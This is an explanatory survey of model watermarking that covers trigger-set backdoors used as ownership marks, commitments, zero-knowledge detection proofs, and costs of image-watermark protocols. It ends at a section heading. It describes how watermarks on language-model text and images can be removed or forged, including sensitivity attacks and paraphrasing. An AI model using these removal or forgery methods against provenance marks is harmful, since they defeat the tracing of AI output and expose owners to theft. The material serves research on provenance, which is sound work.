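# Public and Private Verification of Model Watermarks, and Interactive Proofs of Ownership

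## What a watermark proves and who can check it

A model watermark is a hidden signal that a developer places in an AI model to show later where the model or its output came from. The technique comes from watermarking digital images, audio and video, which dates from the 1990s. Checking for the signal usually requires a secret key, and anyone who learns that key can often remove the mark or copy it onto something else. Cryptographers and machine learning researchers have therefore looked for ways to convince an outsider that a mark is present without revealing enough to remove it.

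### A dispute over a copied model

Suppose a company trains a language model and later accuses a rival of running a stolen copy behind an online service. The rival denies it, and a judge asks for proof. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes what each party can do in such a case. The thief has the full weights (the numbers that make up the model) and controls every answer the service returns. The judge has only black-box access, which means sending queries and reading the answers. White-box access would mean seeing the weights. In cryptographic terms, the owner is the prover, who claims that a watermark is present, and the judge is the verifier, whom the owner must convince.

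White-box access would make the judge's work easier, but Xiong and colleagues point out that if an accusation were enough to open a competitor's weights, dishonest claimants would make accusations in order to steal models. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the difficulty for claimants, which is that without deep access to the defendant's systems, nobody may be able to tell whether a stolen piece of code contributed to a deployed model.

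A 2024 dispute involved something close to a watermark, though nobody had planned it. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, alleged that a model from a Stanford student team had the same structure and code as one from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The Tsinghua researchers had scanned and annotated a collection of ancient bamboo slips and never published the data. The Stanford model could read the slips, and "even the error examples are the same", the Tsinghua professor Liu Zhiyuan said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. Shared mistakes on unpublished data are hard to explain by independent work. Two of the students then apologised and conceded that their architecture was "very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University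 team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, so no judge had to weigh the evidence against a denial.

Huawei, by contrast, denied a similar charge, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). An entity called HonestAGI had made the accusation in a paper posted on GitHub, and Huawei's lab replied that it had developed and trained the model independently. An owner who plans a watermark tries to give the model, before any dispute starts, a feature whose presence in another model would suggest copying.

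### Where the mark sits

A mark in the weights is a pattern in the model's parameters that the owner reads with a secret key, so checking it requires white-box access. A mark in the responses is a trigger set, a collection of chosen inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in odd, pre-arranged ways, such as labeling an abstract picture "automobile". A mark in the outputs is a statistical bias in the model's text or images, and a detector looks for it in the output alone. Xiong and colleagues use "watermark" only for marks in outputs and call a mark on the model itself a "fingerprint", whereas Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, call a trigger set a watermark.

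A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines a watermark as a change to this choice that depends on a secret key, so that a detector with the same key can test for a correlation between key and text. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), by Milis, Sander and colleagues, describes a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which the key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the sampler raises the scores of the green tokens. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation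 of about 6. A text with 100 green tokens is about eight standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

### How showing the secret spends it

An old video watermark by Hartung and Girod makes the problem easy to see. Adelsbach, Barni and colleagues (2005), in *First Summary Report on Asymmetric Watermarking*, use it as their worked example. The owner repeats each bit of the mark many times to get a long sequence $b_i$ of values $+1$ and $-1$, multiplies it by a secret noise sequence $p_i$, also of $+1$ and $-1$, and adds a faint copy to the video values $v_i$:

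$$v'_i = v_i + \alpha\, b_i\, p_i.$$

To read the mark, the owner multiplies the marked video by $p_i$ again and sums over each block of repeated bits. Since $p_i^2 = 1$, the mark adds up across the block, while the picture, which is unrelated to the noise, roughly cancels out. A verifier who receives $p_i$ can run the same test, but can also remove the mark by subtracting $\alpha b_i p_i$, and could do the same to every other video that the owner marked with the same key and mark.

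Trigger sets have the same weakness. Adi and colleagues note that a thief who knows the triggers can retrain the model on them until the odd answers disappear. Keeping the triggers in a sealed court file may not help, because the judge has to send them to the thief's own server to test the model. Xiong and colleagues describe a thief who passes a prompt and response from one lawsuit to an accomplice, who trains the behaviour away before the next lawsuit. An owner could embed several trigger sets and use one per dispute, but embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues instead let the judge draw a fresh test prompt each time from material that a registration authority keeps, so everybody has to trust the judge and the authority.

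Someone who knows the detection key for a text watermark can use it to remove the mark or forge it. Removal means altering the text until the detector no longer finds the mark, while keeping the text useful. Forgery means putting the mark on text the provider's model never wrote, such as a defamatory sentence. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DHMARK*, name both as risks of releasing a detection key. Removal may not require the key. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the example of a conference with an open detector, where an author can repeatedly edit an AI-written submission and query the detector until it reports nothing. How much the detector helps an attacker is a separate question, since, as Milis and colleagues observe, paraphrasing without access to it can already remove a text mark, with some loss of quality. Most providers still keep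 their detectors secret, even as lawmakers increasingly require marks on AI-generated content.

### What a scheme should guarantee

Adi and colleagues give definitions that fit most ownership schemes. A scheme consists of three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret marking key mk and a public verification key vk. Mark takes a model and mk and returns a marked model, which should be about as accurate as the original. Verify takes both keys and a model and returns 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise. Each security goal is defined as a game that an attacker with realistic computing power should have only a negligible probability of winning.

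In the game for *unremovability*, the attacker receives the marked model and vk, and wins by returning a model of similar accuracy on which Verify outputs 0. Without the accuracy condition, the attacker could win by setting all the weights to zero. The game must also limit the attacker's running time, since anyone with enough data and computing power can train a clean model from scratch. The attacker does not receive mk, so the guarantee no longer holds once the owner shows mk to someone untrustworthy.

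*Unforgeability* requires that an attacker who has seen the marked model and vk cannot pose as the owner by producing a model and a marking key that Verify accepts with the owner's vk. For marks in outputs, the term is used more broadly. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) requires that nobody without a source's secret key can produce content that traces to that source.

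*Non-trivial ownership* means that it is hard for an attacker to make a key pair (mk, vk) that fits a model somebody else later trains and marks. If such pairs were easy to make, one person could claim every model on the market. The attacker must fix the pair first because an attacker who has already seen the model can search for inputs on which it happens to behave oddly and call them triggers. Verifiers therefore need evidence of when a claimant fixed the key, although attackers have since found ways to make false claims even with keys fixed in advance.

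### Four arrangements for checking

The four basic ways an owner can let someone else check a watermark differ in who runs the detector and what that person must know.

| Arrangement | Who runs the detector | What outsiders receive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private verification | The owner, or a third party trusted with the secret | A verdict | They must trust whoever holds the secret |
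| Public detection | Anyone | The complete detector | Attackers can run it too |
| Publicly checkable proof | The holder of the secret | A proof for each case | Nothing happens unless the holder cooperates |
| Split key | Anyone with the public part; the owner with both parts | Part of the key | Attackers can target the public part |

Private verification works well in a lawsuit, where an honest judge can keep a secret. A newspaper or a university is less well served because, as Fu and colleagues point out, it must rely on the provider's online detector and may have to show the provider the document it is checking.

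Public detection resembles public-key cryptography, in which one key signs and another checks. According to Adelsbach and colleagues, the public key must not help anyone remove the mark, insert it elsewhere or work out the private key, and the mark must still survive ordinary alterations. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes public methods that are both secure and robust as very scarce.

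A publicly checkable proof lets the owner keep the detector secret. The owner runs the detector and publishes evidence, which anyone can check, that it ran correctly. Outsiders still depend on the owner's cooperation because they cannot run the detector themselves. An owner that does not want to admit its model wrote a harmful text can decline to issue the proof.

The split key goes back to Hartung and Girod, who published the true value of $p_i$ at a fraction $1/n$ of the positions and random values everywhere else. The mark repeats each bit many times, so this partial key still finds it. Adelsbach and colleagues show that the idea fails as public-key watermarking, because an attacker can subtract the published part so that the public test finds nothing, or add it to a different video so that the video passes. The owner's full key still finds the mark after the subtraction. Milis and colleagues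 build on this advantage of the full key for text and have the owner compare the public and private signals for signs of tampering.

Papers use "publicly verifiable" for different arrangements, so it is safer to check who runs the detector, and with what information, than to rely on the term. Adi and colleagues apply it to an interactive protocol between the owner and a verifier, in which the owner can reuse the same verification key. Fu and colleagues use it to mean that third parties can check the evidence from public information, while the ability to create valid evidence remains controlled. *PP-Mark* (2026) applies it to a scheme that ties an output to the context of its generation through zero-knowledge proofs, and Milis and colleagues use it for digital signatures inside a text.

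### Commitments and dates

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. In the notation of Adi and colleagues, the owner of a secret $x$ draws a random string $r$ and publishes $c = \mathrm{Com}(x, r)$. The owner can later open the commitment by showing $x$ and $r$, and anyone can check that they match $c$. The commitment is *hiding* if $c$ reveals nothing useful about $x$, and *binding* if the owner cannot open it to any other value.

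A hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length string, gives a simple example. Let $x$ be the sentence "picture 17 gets the label automobile". The owner draws 256 random bits $r$, computes $c = \text{SHA-256}(x \,\|\, r)$, where the bars mean that one string follows the other, and publishes the resulting 64 hexadecimal characters. If the owner hashed $x$ alone, a thief who suspected picture 17 and knew that the model has ten labels could hash all ten possible sentences and see which one matched. Adding $r$ means that the thief would also have to guess 256 random bits. To open $c$ falsely as "picture 17 gets the label frog", the owner would need a second input with the same hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make such collisions infeasible to find.

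A commitment helps in a dispute only if it has a reliable date. Adi and colleagues require the owner to publish the verification key before any verification, for instance on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain, so that nobody can inspect a model and invent a key to fit it. A timestamp shows that the committed value existed by a certain day, but not who created it or whether it describes a working mark, since a commitment to random noise looks just like a commitment to a trigger set. The owner could settle whether it describes a working mark by opening the commitment, but that would again reveal the secret.

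### Proofs that keep the secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a statement about the committed secret without opening the commitment. For a watermark, the statement would be something like "I know a key that matches this commitment, and with that key the detector finds a mark in this model." Adelsbach and colleagues set out the requirements. *Completeness* means an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. *Soundness* means a cheating prover with a false statement has only a tiny probability of success, for example at most $2^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a security level the designers choose. The zero-knowledge property is easier to explain with an example.

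Take a toy version of a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, with arithmetic modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps. The prover knows a secret exponent $x = 7$ and has published $y = 2^7 = 13$. At realistic sizes, ordinary computers cannot feasibly recover $x$ from $y$. The proof has three moves:

1. The prover picks a random $k = 4$ and sends $t = 2^4 = 16$.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say $c = 3$.
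3. The prover answers with $s = k + cx = 25$, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier checks that $2^s = t \cdot y^c$. Here $2^3 = 8$, and $16 \cdot 13^3$ is also 8 modulo 23, so the proof passes. A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same $t$ could subtract one answer from the other and calculate $x$. Someone who does not know $x$ can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and passes the check one time in eleven. Real systems use far larger numbers or repeat the exchange.

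The verifier can write such a record alone by choosing $c = 2$ and $s = 5$ first and then solving for $t$, which gives $t = 4$. The record (4, 2, 5) passes the check, because $2^5 = 9$ and $4 \cdot 13^2 = 9$ modulo 23, and the verifier never needed to know $x$. Cryptographers call such a procedure a *simulator*. If it produces records with the same distribution as genuine ones, the verifier cannot have learned anything about the secret from the genuine ones. The full definition is stricter than this example because it requires a simulator for every possible verifier, including dishonest ones who choose their challenges strategically. It also allows the simulator to reset the verifier and try again.

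The simulator also explains why an interactive proof may convince only the person who takes part. A judge who chose $c$ after receiving $t$ knows that the prover could not have worked backwards. A journalist who sees the three numbers the next day cannot be sure of that, because the owner and the judge could have agreed on $c$ beforehand, or the judge could have made up the whole record. To convince many people, an owner would have to repeat the proof live with each of them.

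Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way round this in 1986. In the Fiat-Shamir transform, the prover computes the challenge without a verifier, as a hash of the statement and the first message, $c = H(\text{statement}, y, t)$. Working backwards now fails, because any change to $t$ changes $c$ unpredictably. The prover can email $t$ and $s$ or post them on a website, and any reader can recompute the hash and run the check.

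The transform lets a cheat try values of $t$ in private until one gives a challenge they can answer, which takes about eleven attempts if there are eleven possible challenges. A soundness error of one in a million may satisfy a judge in a live exchange, but it is useless against a cheat who can compute millions of hashes a second, so non-interactive proofs need a much smaller soundness error. The hash must also cover the whole statement. If it leaves out $y$, a cheat can choose $t$ and $s$ first and then solve for a $y$ that fits. The usual security argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function quite is.

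### Presence, authorship and ownership

Even a flawless proof of this kind establishes only that a mark is present, meaning that a particular detector gives a positive result with a particular key. Adelsbach and colleagues warn that the verifier cannot tell from it whether the prover embedded the mark, someone else did, or the result is a false positive. Zero-knowledge proofs make this harder to determine, because the verifier never sees the mark and so cannot check it for identifying information such as the owner's signature.

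Proving that a particular party placed the mark also requires evidence of who controls the key and when that person fixed it. A thief may add a second mark to a stolen model, which Adi and colleagues call ownership piracy. The model then carries both marks, and each party can truthfully claim to have placed one. If the real owner has kept an original, a court could use as evidence that it carries only the owner's mark, while any copy the thief produces should carry both. For text, Fu and colleagues stress that a valid detection does not establish the origin of a whole document, since anyone can paste a marked passage into another text. Milis and colleagues cite an attack that changes the meaning of a marked text by swapping a few words while the mark survives.

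Ownership depends on contracts and licences, which a watermark detector cannot check. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The connection came out after Kimi employees examined Cursor's model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). If Kimi's weights had contained a watermark that survived Cursor's further training, a detector would have correctly found it, but the result would not have been evidence of theft, because Cursor had access through a licensed hosting company. Kimi's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership".

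## Proving an image watermark without revealing it

The first zero-knowledge proofs for watermarks dealt with photographs. Image watermarks suit such proofs because their detectors mostly multiply, add and compare, and cryptographers already knew how to prove that those operations were done correctly on hidden numbers. Adelsbach and colleagues credit the idea to Gopalakrishnan, Memon and Vora, whose 1999 protocol had the owner encrypt the mark and show that it correlated with the image. The protocol gave the verifier a good estimate of the correlation, which is more than the verifier needs and enough to help an attacker.

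### Hiding one mark among many

*Cryptography Meets Watermarking*, by Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi, describes a different method that Scott Craver proposed in 1999. The owner picks a secret exponent $e$ and uses $a^e$ modulo a large prime as the watermark. Nobody else can feasibly work out $e$ from it. After embedding this mark, the owner searches for other patterns that the detector finds in the marked image even though nobody embedded them. The owner then publishes the real mark and these fakes together in random order.

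To prove ownership, the owner shows that they know the exponent behind one mark on the list without revealing which mark. In each round, the owner multiplies every mark by a fresh random power of $a$ and publishes the products in shuffled order. The verifier then flips a coin. On heads, the owner reveals all the random exponents, which shows that the products came from the list. On tails, the owner reveals the full exponent of one product. A cheater who knows no exponent has a one-half chance of passing each round, so their chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

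A thief cannot tell which mark is real, and removing all of them should ruin the picture, because the fakes contain large parts of it. But the thief can remove the marks one at a time, requesting a proof after each removal, until the owner's proof fails. The last mark removed was the real one. With $n$ marks this takes about $n/2$ requests, so doubling the number of marks only doubles the thief's work, whereas adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, add that nothing clearly stops a dishonest owner from making fake marks with known exponents.

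Adelsbach and Sadeghi then gave the first precise definition of zero-knowledge watermark detection. Both parties have the image and commitments to the mark and, where the detector uses them, to the original image and the detection key. The owner must prove that they know values that open these commitments and make the detector return "true". The definition has to include the commitments because otherwise a protocol in which the owner hands over the mark at the start would also count as zero-knowledge. As Adelsbach and Sadeghi later pointed out in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, the run itself would add nothing to what the verifier already had.

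### The detector's arithmetic on committed numbers

Their protocols work with a well-known watermark by Cox and colleagues. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. The mark is a sequence of about 1,000 random numbers $w_i$, and the owner uses it to nudge the largest coefficients slightly up or down. A *blind* detector works without the original image. It takes the coefficients $x_i$ of the image in question and tests whether

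$$\frac{\sum_i x_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}} \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a public threshold. In an unmarked image the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The division stops an image from passing merely because its coefficients are large.

Suppose the original image has four coefficients, $(7, -3, 5, 4)$, and the mark is $(2, -1, 1, -1)$. Adding them gives the marked image $(9, -4, 6, 3)$. Multiplying the marked image by the mark, coefficient by coefficient, and summing gives $18 + 4 + 6 - 3 = 25$. Dividing by the length of the marked image's vector, $\sqrt{142}$, gives a score of 2.10, which passes a threshold of 2. The original scores 1.81 and fails. The gap is narrow with four coefficients, and real marks are long partly to widen it.

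Square roots are awkward to handle inside commitments, so the protocol squares both sides. If $A$ is the sum of products, the protocol checks that $A \ge 0$ and that $A^2 - \delta^2 \sum x_i^2 \ge 0$. In the example, the second expression is $625 - 568 = 57$.

The owner commits to each element of the mark separately, with

$$C_i = g^{w_i} h^{r_i} \bmod n,$$

where $g$, $h$ and $n$ are public and $r_i$ is random. These commitments are *homomorphic*, which means that anyone can calculate with the hidden values by calculating with the commitments. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and raising a commitment to the power 9 gives a commitment to nine times its value. The blind protocol then runs as follows, with small random numbers $r = (5, 3, 8, 2)$ for the example:

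1. The owner gives the verifier $C_1, \dots, C_4$, which hide 2, −1, 1 and −1.
2. The verifier raises each commitment to the matching image coefficient and multiplies the results: $C_A = C_1^{9} C_2^{-4} C_3^{6} C_4^{3} = g^{25} h^{87}$. The verifier now has a commitment to $A$ but cannot read the 25 from it.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the number in $C_A$ is not negative.
4. The owner sends a commitment to 625 and proves that it contains the square of the number in $C_A$.
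5. The verifier calculates $4 \times 142 = 568$ from public values and divides the new commitment by $g^{568}$, which leaves a commitment to 57.
6. The owner proves that this last number is not negative either, and the verifier accepts.

The 2001 protocol lacked step 3, which Adelsbach and colleagues included in 2002. Without it, an image with every sign reversed would also pass, since its sum is −25 and the square of −25 is 625.

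A later version proves that a hidden number is not negative by using Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative integer is a sum of four integer squares. For 57, the owner can use $7^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 0^2$. The owner commits to the four squares, proves that each is a square, and proves that they add up to the number in the original commitment. No negative number is a sum of squares, so a cheating owner with a negative number has no four squares to commit to.

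The owner cannot substitute a more convenient sum in step 2, because the verifier calculates $C_A$. To cheat, the owner would have to break one of the smaller proofs or open a commitment to a different value. An owner who knew which power of $h$ equals $g$ could easily open a commitment to a different value by changing $w_i$ and adjusting $r_i$ to compensate. So either the verifier must help choose $g$, $h$ and $n$, or a trusted party must choose them.

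The protocol hides the mark but not the image being examined, which both parties need to see. *VOW* (2026) points this out about the early image protocols, and its own protocol hides the text being examined as well. The owner can also use the 2001 protocol to prove that the committed mark is absent, by showing in the last step that the final number is negative.

### A certificate that works without the registration centre

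Adelsbach and Sadeghi tied a hidden mark to a named person through a registration centre that everyone trusts. A photographer sends the centre a signed copy of a new picture. The centre checks that the picture does not resemble any already on its register, then generates a random mark and embeds it in the picture. It also signs a certificate containing the photographer's identity, the detection threshold, and commitments to the mark and to the coefficients of the original. The photographer receives the marked picture, the certificate and the numbers that open the commitments, then publishes only marked copies and keeps the original secret.

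Later, a magazine that wants to buy the picture can ask the photographer for proof. The photographer sends the certificate, the magazine checks the centre's signature on it, and the two run the detection protocol. The centre takes no part. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this a *direct* proof of ownership, because a buyer can check the seller's claim before any dispute arises.

In their later paper, Adelsbach and Sadeghi describe a scheme for disputes between two claimants. Both present committed marks with timestamps, and if both marks are in the picture, the claimant with the older timestamp wins. But the real author may not know about the dispute, so the winner may be just the earlier of two impostors. The registration centre reduces this risk by refusing pictures that resemble registered ones, although it can protect only authors who register before anyone copies their work.

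Direct proofs need a *non-blind* detector, which also uses the original. With a blind detector, a dishonest photographer could embed a certified mark in somebody else's picture and then prove ownership of that picture. The non-blind detector subtracts the registered original from the disputed picture and tests the difference for the mark. In the four-value example, the difference is exactly the mark, $(2, -1, 1, -1)$, and the score rises to 2.65. If the disputed picture is a different photograph, the difference is mostly unrelated content.

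This does not rule out cheating altogether. The photographer knows the original and the mark, and may be able to construct an image that passes. Adelsbach and Sadeghi argue that such an image would most likely look random or badly damaged, so nobody would want proof of who owned it. They did not test this, but suggested adding a proof that the disputed picture stays within set limits of the original. The centre is a more serious weakness, because it stores every original with its mark and could remove any of the marks.

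### What a proof cost in 2005

The proof takes much more work in the non-blind protocol because the original image is secret. In the blind protocol, the verifier multiplies hidden numbers by public ones, which homomorphic commitments allow without the owner's help. In the non-blind protocol, both the watermark and the difference between the images are hidden, so the owner has to prove every multiplication.

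Adelsbach, Rohe and Sadeghi (2005), in *Non-interactive Watermark Detection for a Correlation-Based Watermarking Scheme*, used the Fiat-Shamir transform to make each part of the proof non-interactive, and built a prototype in Java. They calculated that for a mark with $m$ elements, the owner and verifier together need $30m + 151$ modular exponentiations, the slowest of the operations involved. With 1,000 elements, the owner performs 14,084 and the verifier 16,067.

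| Elements in the mark | Running time | Data predicted by the formula | Data measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 s | 0.15 MB | 0.22 MB |
| 400 | 3 min 42 s | 0.57 MB | 0.80 MB |
| 1,000 | 9 min 9 s | 1.40 MB | 1.96 MB |

One desktop computer with an Athlon 1200 processor ran both sides. The times exclude 4 minutes 20 seconds of preparation, which the parties do only once. Compression reduced the largest transfer to 1.44 MB. Adelsbach and colleagues concluded that the method was practical. Nine minutes is short enough for a lawsuit, but it would have been far too slow for a picture agency checking thousands of images a day.

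To reach these times they also had to change the watermark. Cox and colleagues mark the largest coefficients of the original image, but a verifier who cannot see the original does not know which those are. One solution is to extend the mark over the whole image and fill the unused positions with zeros, but at the prototype's rate of about 0.55 seconds per element, a 512 by 512 pixel image would take about 40 hours. The prototype instead used a fixed, public set of positions, so an attacker also knows where to concentrate the damage.

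### What the answer gives away

According to Adelsbach and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof keeps the mark as secure as if the owner had revealed only the detector's yes or no. But an attacker who can get that answer for many altered images may be able to reconstruct the mark from the answers. *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, by El Choubassi and Moulin, describes the general method, known as a *sensitivity attack*, in which the attacker estimates the watermark from repeated outputs of the detector and then removes it from the image.

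The four-value image shows why this works. Its score of 2.10 is just above the threshold, so small changes can reverse the answer. If the attacker raises the second coefficient from −4 to −1, the answer changes to no, but if they lower it to −7, the answer stays yes. The attacker learns from this that the second element of the mark is negative, even though each proof worked correctly and revealed only its result. Similar tests on the other coefficients reveal the rest of the mark.

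Linnartz and van Dijk had already studied the sensitivity attack on ordinary detectors in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998), before the zero-knowledge protocols appeared. The attack has also worked in practice. Westfeld succeeded with a specialised form of it in the first BOWS contest, which invited people to erase a watermark while keeping the images as good as possible.

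Adelsbach and Sadeghi mention a faster version of their protocol in which the owner opens the last commitment, so the verifier in the example would see the number 57. They warn that repeating this for different images makes such attacks possible. An attacker who sees exact scores can work out how much each change mattered. The full protocol reveals only a yes or no, depending on which side of the threshold the image is on, so the attacker needs more queries.

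Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González (2008), in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks*, observed that the earlier zero-knowledge detectors all used linear correlation, which is vulnerable to sensitivity attacks, and that the zero-knowledge proof does not protect against them. They built a proof around a different statistical test that resists them better. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2017), in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, studied a detector that learns to recognise when somebody is probing it, and how an attacker who knows this might respond.

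The simplest defence is to limit the number of answers. Since nobody can run the test without the owner, the owner can count requests and refuse anyone who repeatedly submits slightly altered versions of the same photograph. If the owner proves the mark only in copies they have found themselves, an attacker gets very few useful answers.

The disadvantage is that the owner, or someone who holds the owner's secrets, must be available for each new check. A live protocol needs the owner online for the whole exchange, with the opening numbers at hand. A non-interactive proof avoids that, but it covers only one version of the image, so the owner has to make another proof if someone crops the picture. The registration centre's certificate does not help, because it removes only the centre from later checks.

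### Newer proofs for larger images

Modern proof systems can handle much larger calculations. Goren, Katzir and colleagues (2025) use them in *NoisePrints* for images from diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing random noise. They found that the finished image still correlates with its starting noise, so the noise can serve as a watermark without changing the image. The creator keeps the random seed that produced the noise, and the detector again computes a correlation and compares it with a threshold. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the average correlation was 0.48, and a threshold of 0.10 is enough to keep a random seed's chance of passing at $2^{-128}$.

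The creator can prove a match without revealing the seed. Part of the seed can be a public statement of ownership, which ties the proof to a named person. The calculation, over about 266,000 values, was too large for the proof software's memory, so Goren and colleagues divided it into pieces of about 700 values and used commitments to link the partial sums. Each piece takes 0.77 seconds to prove. Proving the roughly 380 pieces in sequence would take nearly five minutes, but they can be proved in parallel. Combining them takes 0.92 seconds more. The method cannot show whether a picture is AI-generated, because someone could alter a real photograph to correlate with noise they chose.

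*TIM* (Si, Lin and Chen, 2026) uses a blind watermark that an owner embeds in an existing image. The watermark relies on an integer version of the cosine transform, with a secret seed and secret embedding positions. Ordinary extraction would require the owner to reveal both secrets. The owner can instead prove that the extraction ran correctly without revealing them, and anyone can check the proof.

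These proof systems require the detector to be expressed as a fixed network of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. A single circuit for a whole high-resolution image would be very large, so TIM uses two existing proof systems, Nova and Spartan, to break the extraction into repeated steps. Each step must be securely linked to the state left by the previous one, and Si and colleagues organise these states in a hierarchy to reduce memory use and hashing. A fixed circuit also works poorly on images that have changed since marking, so TIM decides by a vote with a threshold, which allows the mark to survive some errors.

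Si and colleagues report that TIM takes 5.61 minutes to generate a proof for a 4K image, which has about eight million pixels, with peak memory use of 9.61 GB. At the 2005 prototype's rate, a mark with one element per pixel would have taken more than seven weeks. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from a non-blind detector on a much slower computer and includes the verifier's work. Si and colleagues call TIM the first publicly verifiable blind watermark to keep such sensitive parameters private. TIM hides both the mark and its positions, whereas the 2001 blind protocol hid the mark but let anyone work out which coefficients carried it.

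An owner can now produce such a proof on a well-equipped home computer, but needs a new one for each altered copy. *PP-Mark* partly avoids this by combining two checks. The public check is a detection score that anyone can calculate in 0.72 seconds, and it tolerates common changes such as compression. For stronger assurance, the producer issues a zero-knowledge receipt showing that the watermark was embedded according to the rules, which is projected to take 17.0 seconds per receipt. The receipt is tied to a hash of the exact pixels, so a compressed copy can still pass the public check but needs a new receipt to pass the full one.

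## Committed trigger sets: the protocol of Adi and colleagues

The detectors for image watermarks are short formulas, so a proof about one only has to cover some arithmetic. Proofs about trigger sets are harder because the detector includes a whole neural network and somebody has to judge whether the owner's labels are wrong. Adi and colleagues combined trigger sets with commitments in 2018. In an appendix, they sketched how an owner could prove the mark's presence any number of times without revealing the triggers.

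Adi and colleagues based their watermark on the *backdoor* attack, in which someone trains a model to give chosen wrong answers to certain inputs while it behaves normally on everything else. This works because large networks have more parameters than their task needs and can memorise some odd answers with little effect on their other answers. If only the owner knows about the backdoor, it can serve as evidence of ownership.

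### Keys made from wrong answers

The owner begins by running KeyGen, which picks $m$ trigger inputs $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and a wrong label $l_i$ for each. "Wrong" means different from what a person would say. An abstract picture has no right label, so any label counts as wrong. KeyGen then draws random strings $r_i$ and $s_i$ and commits to each input and each label separately:

$$c_i = \mathrm{Com}(t_i, r_i), \qquad d_i = \mathrm{Com}(l_i, s_i).$$

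The marking key consists of the triggers, their labels and the random strings. The verification key is the list of commitments. 100 triggers require 200 commitments, which take up 6,400 bytes if each is a SHA-256 hash. Mark then trains the model on the triggers and the ordinary training data.

Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, and makes three checks:

1. Every label in the marking key is wrong.
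2. The triggers, labels and random strings match the commitments.
3. The model gives the committed label for all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the triggers.

Without the first check, anyone could commit to a hundred ordinary photographs of cats with the label "cat" and claim ownership of any decent classifier.

Adi and colleagues prove that the scheme meets their security goals if the commitments are secure and the backdoor is *strong*. The proof uses the commitments' hiding property to show that the verification key does not help a thief remove the mark, since the thief could not tell if someone replaced the commitments one by one with commitments to unrelated triggers. The commitments are also binding, so a claimant cannot swap in new triggers after seeing a model.

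The protocol's security depends more on the strong backdoor. By definition, anyone who can remove it quickly could use the same method to turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate one in the same time. Removing the mark must therefore be about as hard as training a new model. Adi and colleagues assume that backdoors in real networks are strong but do not prove it, so the guarantee against removal is only as good as the experimental evidence.

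### How many triggers an owner needs

An innocent model will match a few of the committed labels by luck, so the owner needs enough triggers to make a lucky pass practically impossible. Adi and colleagues consider a false claimant who commits to triggers before seeing the model. If the triggers are ordinary photographs with wrong labels, an accurate model will label most of them correctly and the claim will fail. If they are meaningless pictures, Adi and colleagues assume the model labels them at random, so with $L$ possible labels it matches each committed label with probability $1/L$.

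To pass, the claimant needs matches on a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the $m$ triggers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent random events strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

$$P \le e^{-2m(1 - \varepsilon - 1/L)^2}.$$

For the probability to be at most $2^{-n}$, the owner needs

$$m \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2(1 - \varepsilon - 1/L)^2}.$$

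The paper prints a different bound, whose denominator, $1/L + \varepsilon - 1$, is negative for any sensible choice of $L$ and $\varepsilon$, so zero triggers would satisfy it. With the corrected formula, a ten-class model with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n = 128$ needs 70 triggers ($88.7 / 1.28 = 69.3$, rounded up). Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here, and an exact binomial calculation gives 48.

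By the same formula, a model with two classes would need 278 triggers, because a random guess is right half the time. Raising the tolerance to 30% on the ten-class model requires 124 triggers. An owner who expects a thief to damage the mark can therefore embed more triggers and accept a lower score.

The 2018 experiments supported the assumption about random labels reasonably well. An unmarked ten-class model matched the labels of 7 of 100 triggers, and an unmarked hundred-class model matched 1. But the calculation covers only claimants who choose their triggers blindly, and later attackers chose theirs more carefully.

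### A fresh trigger set for every proof

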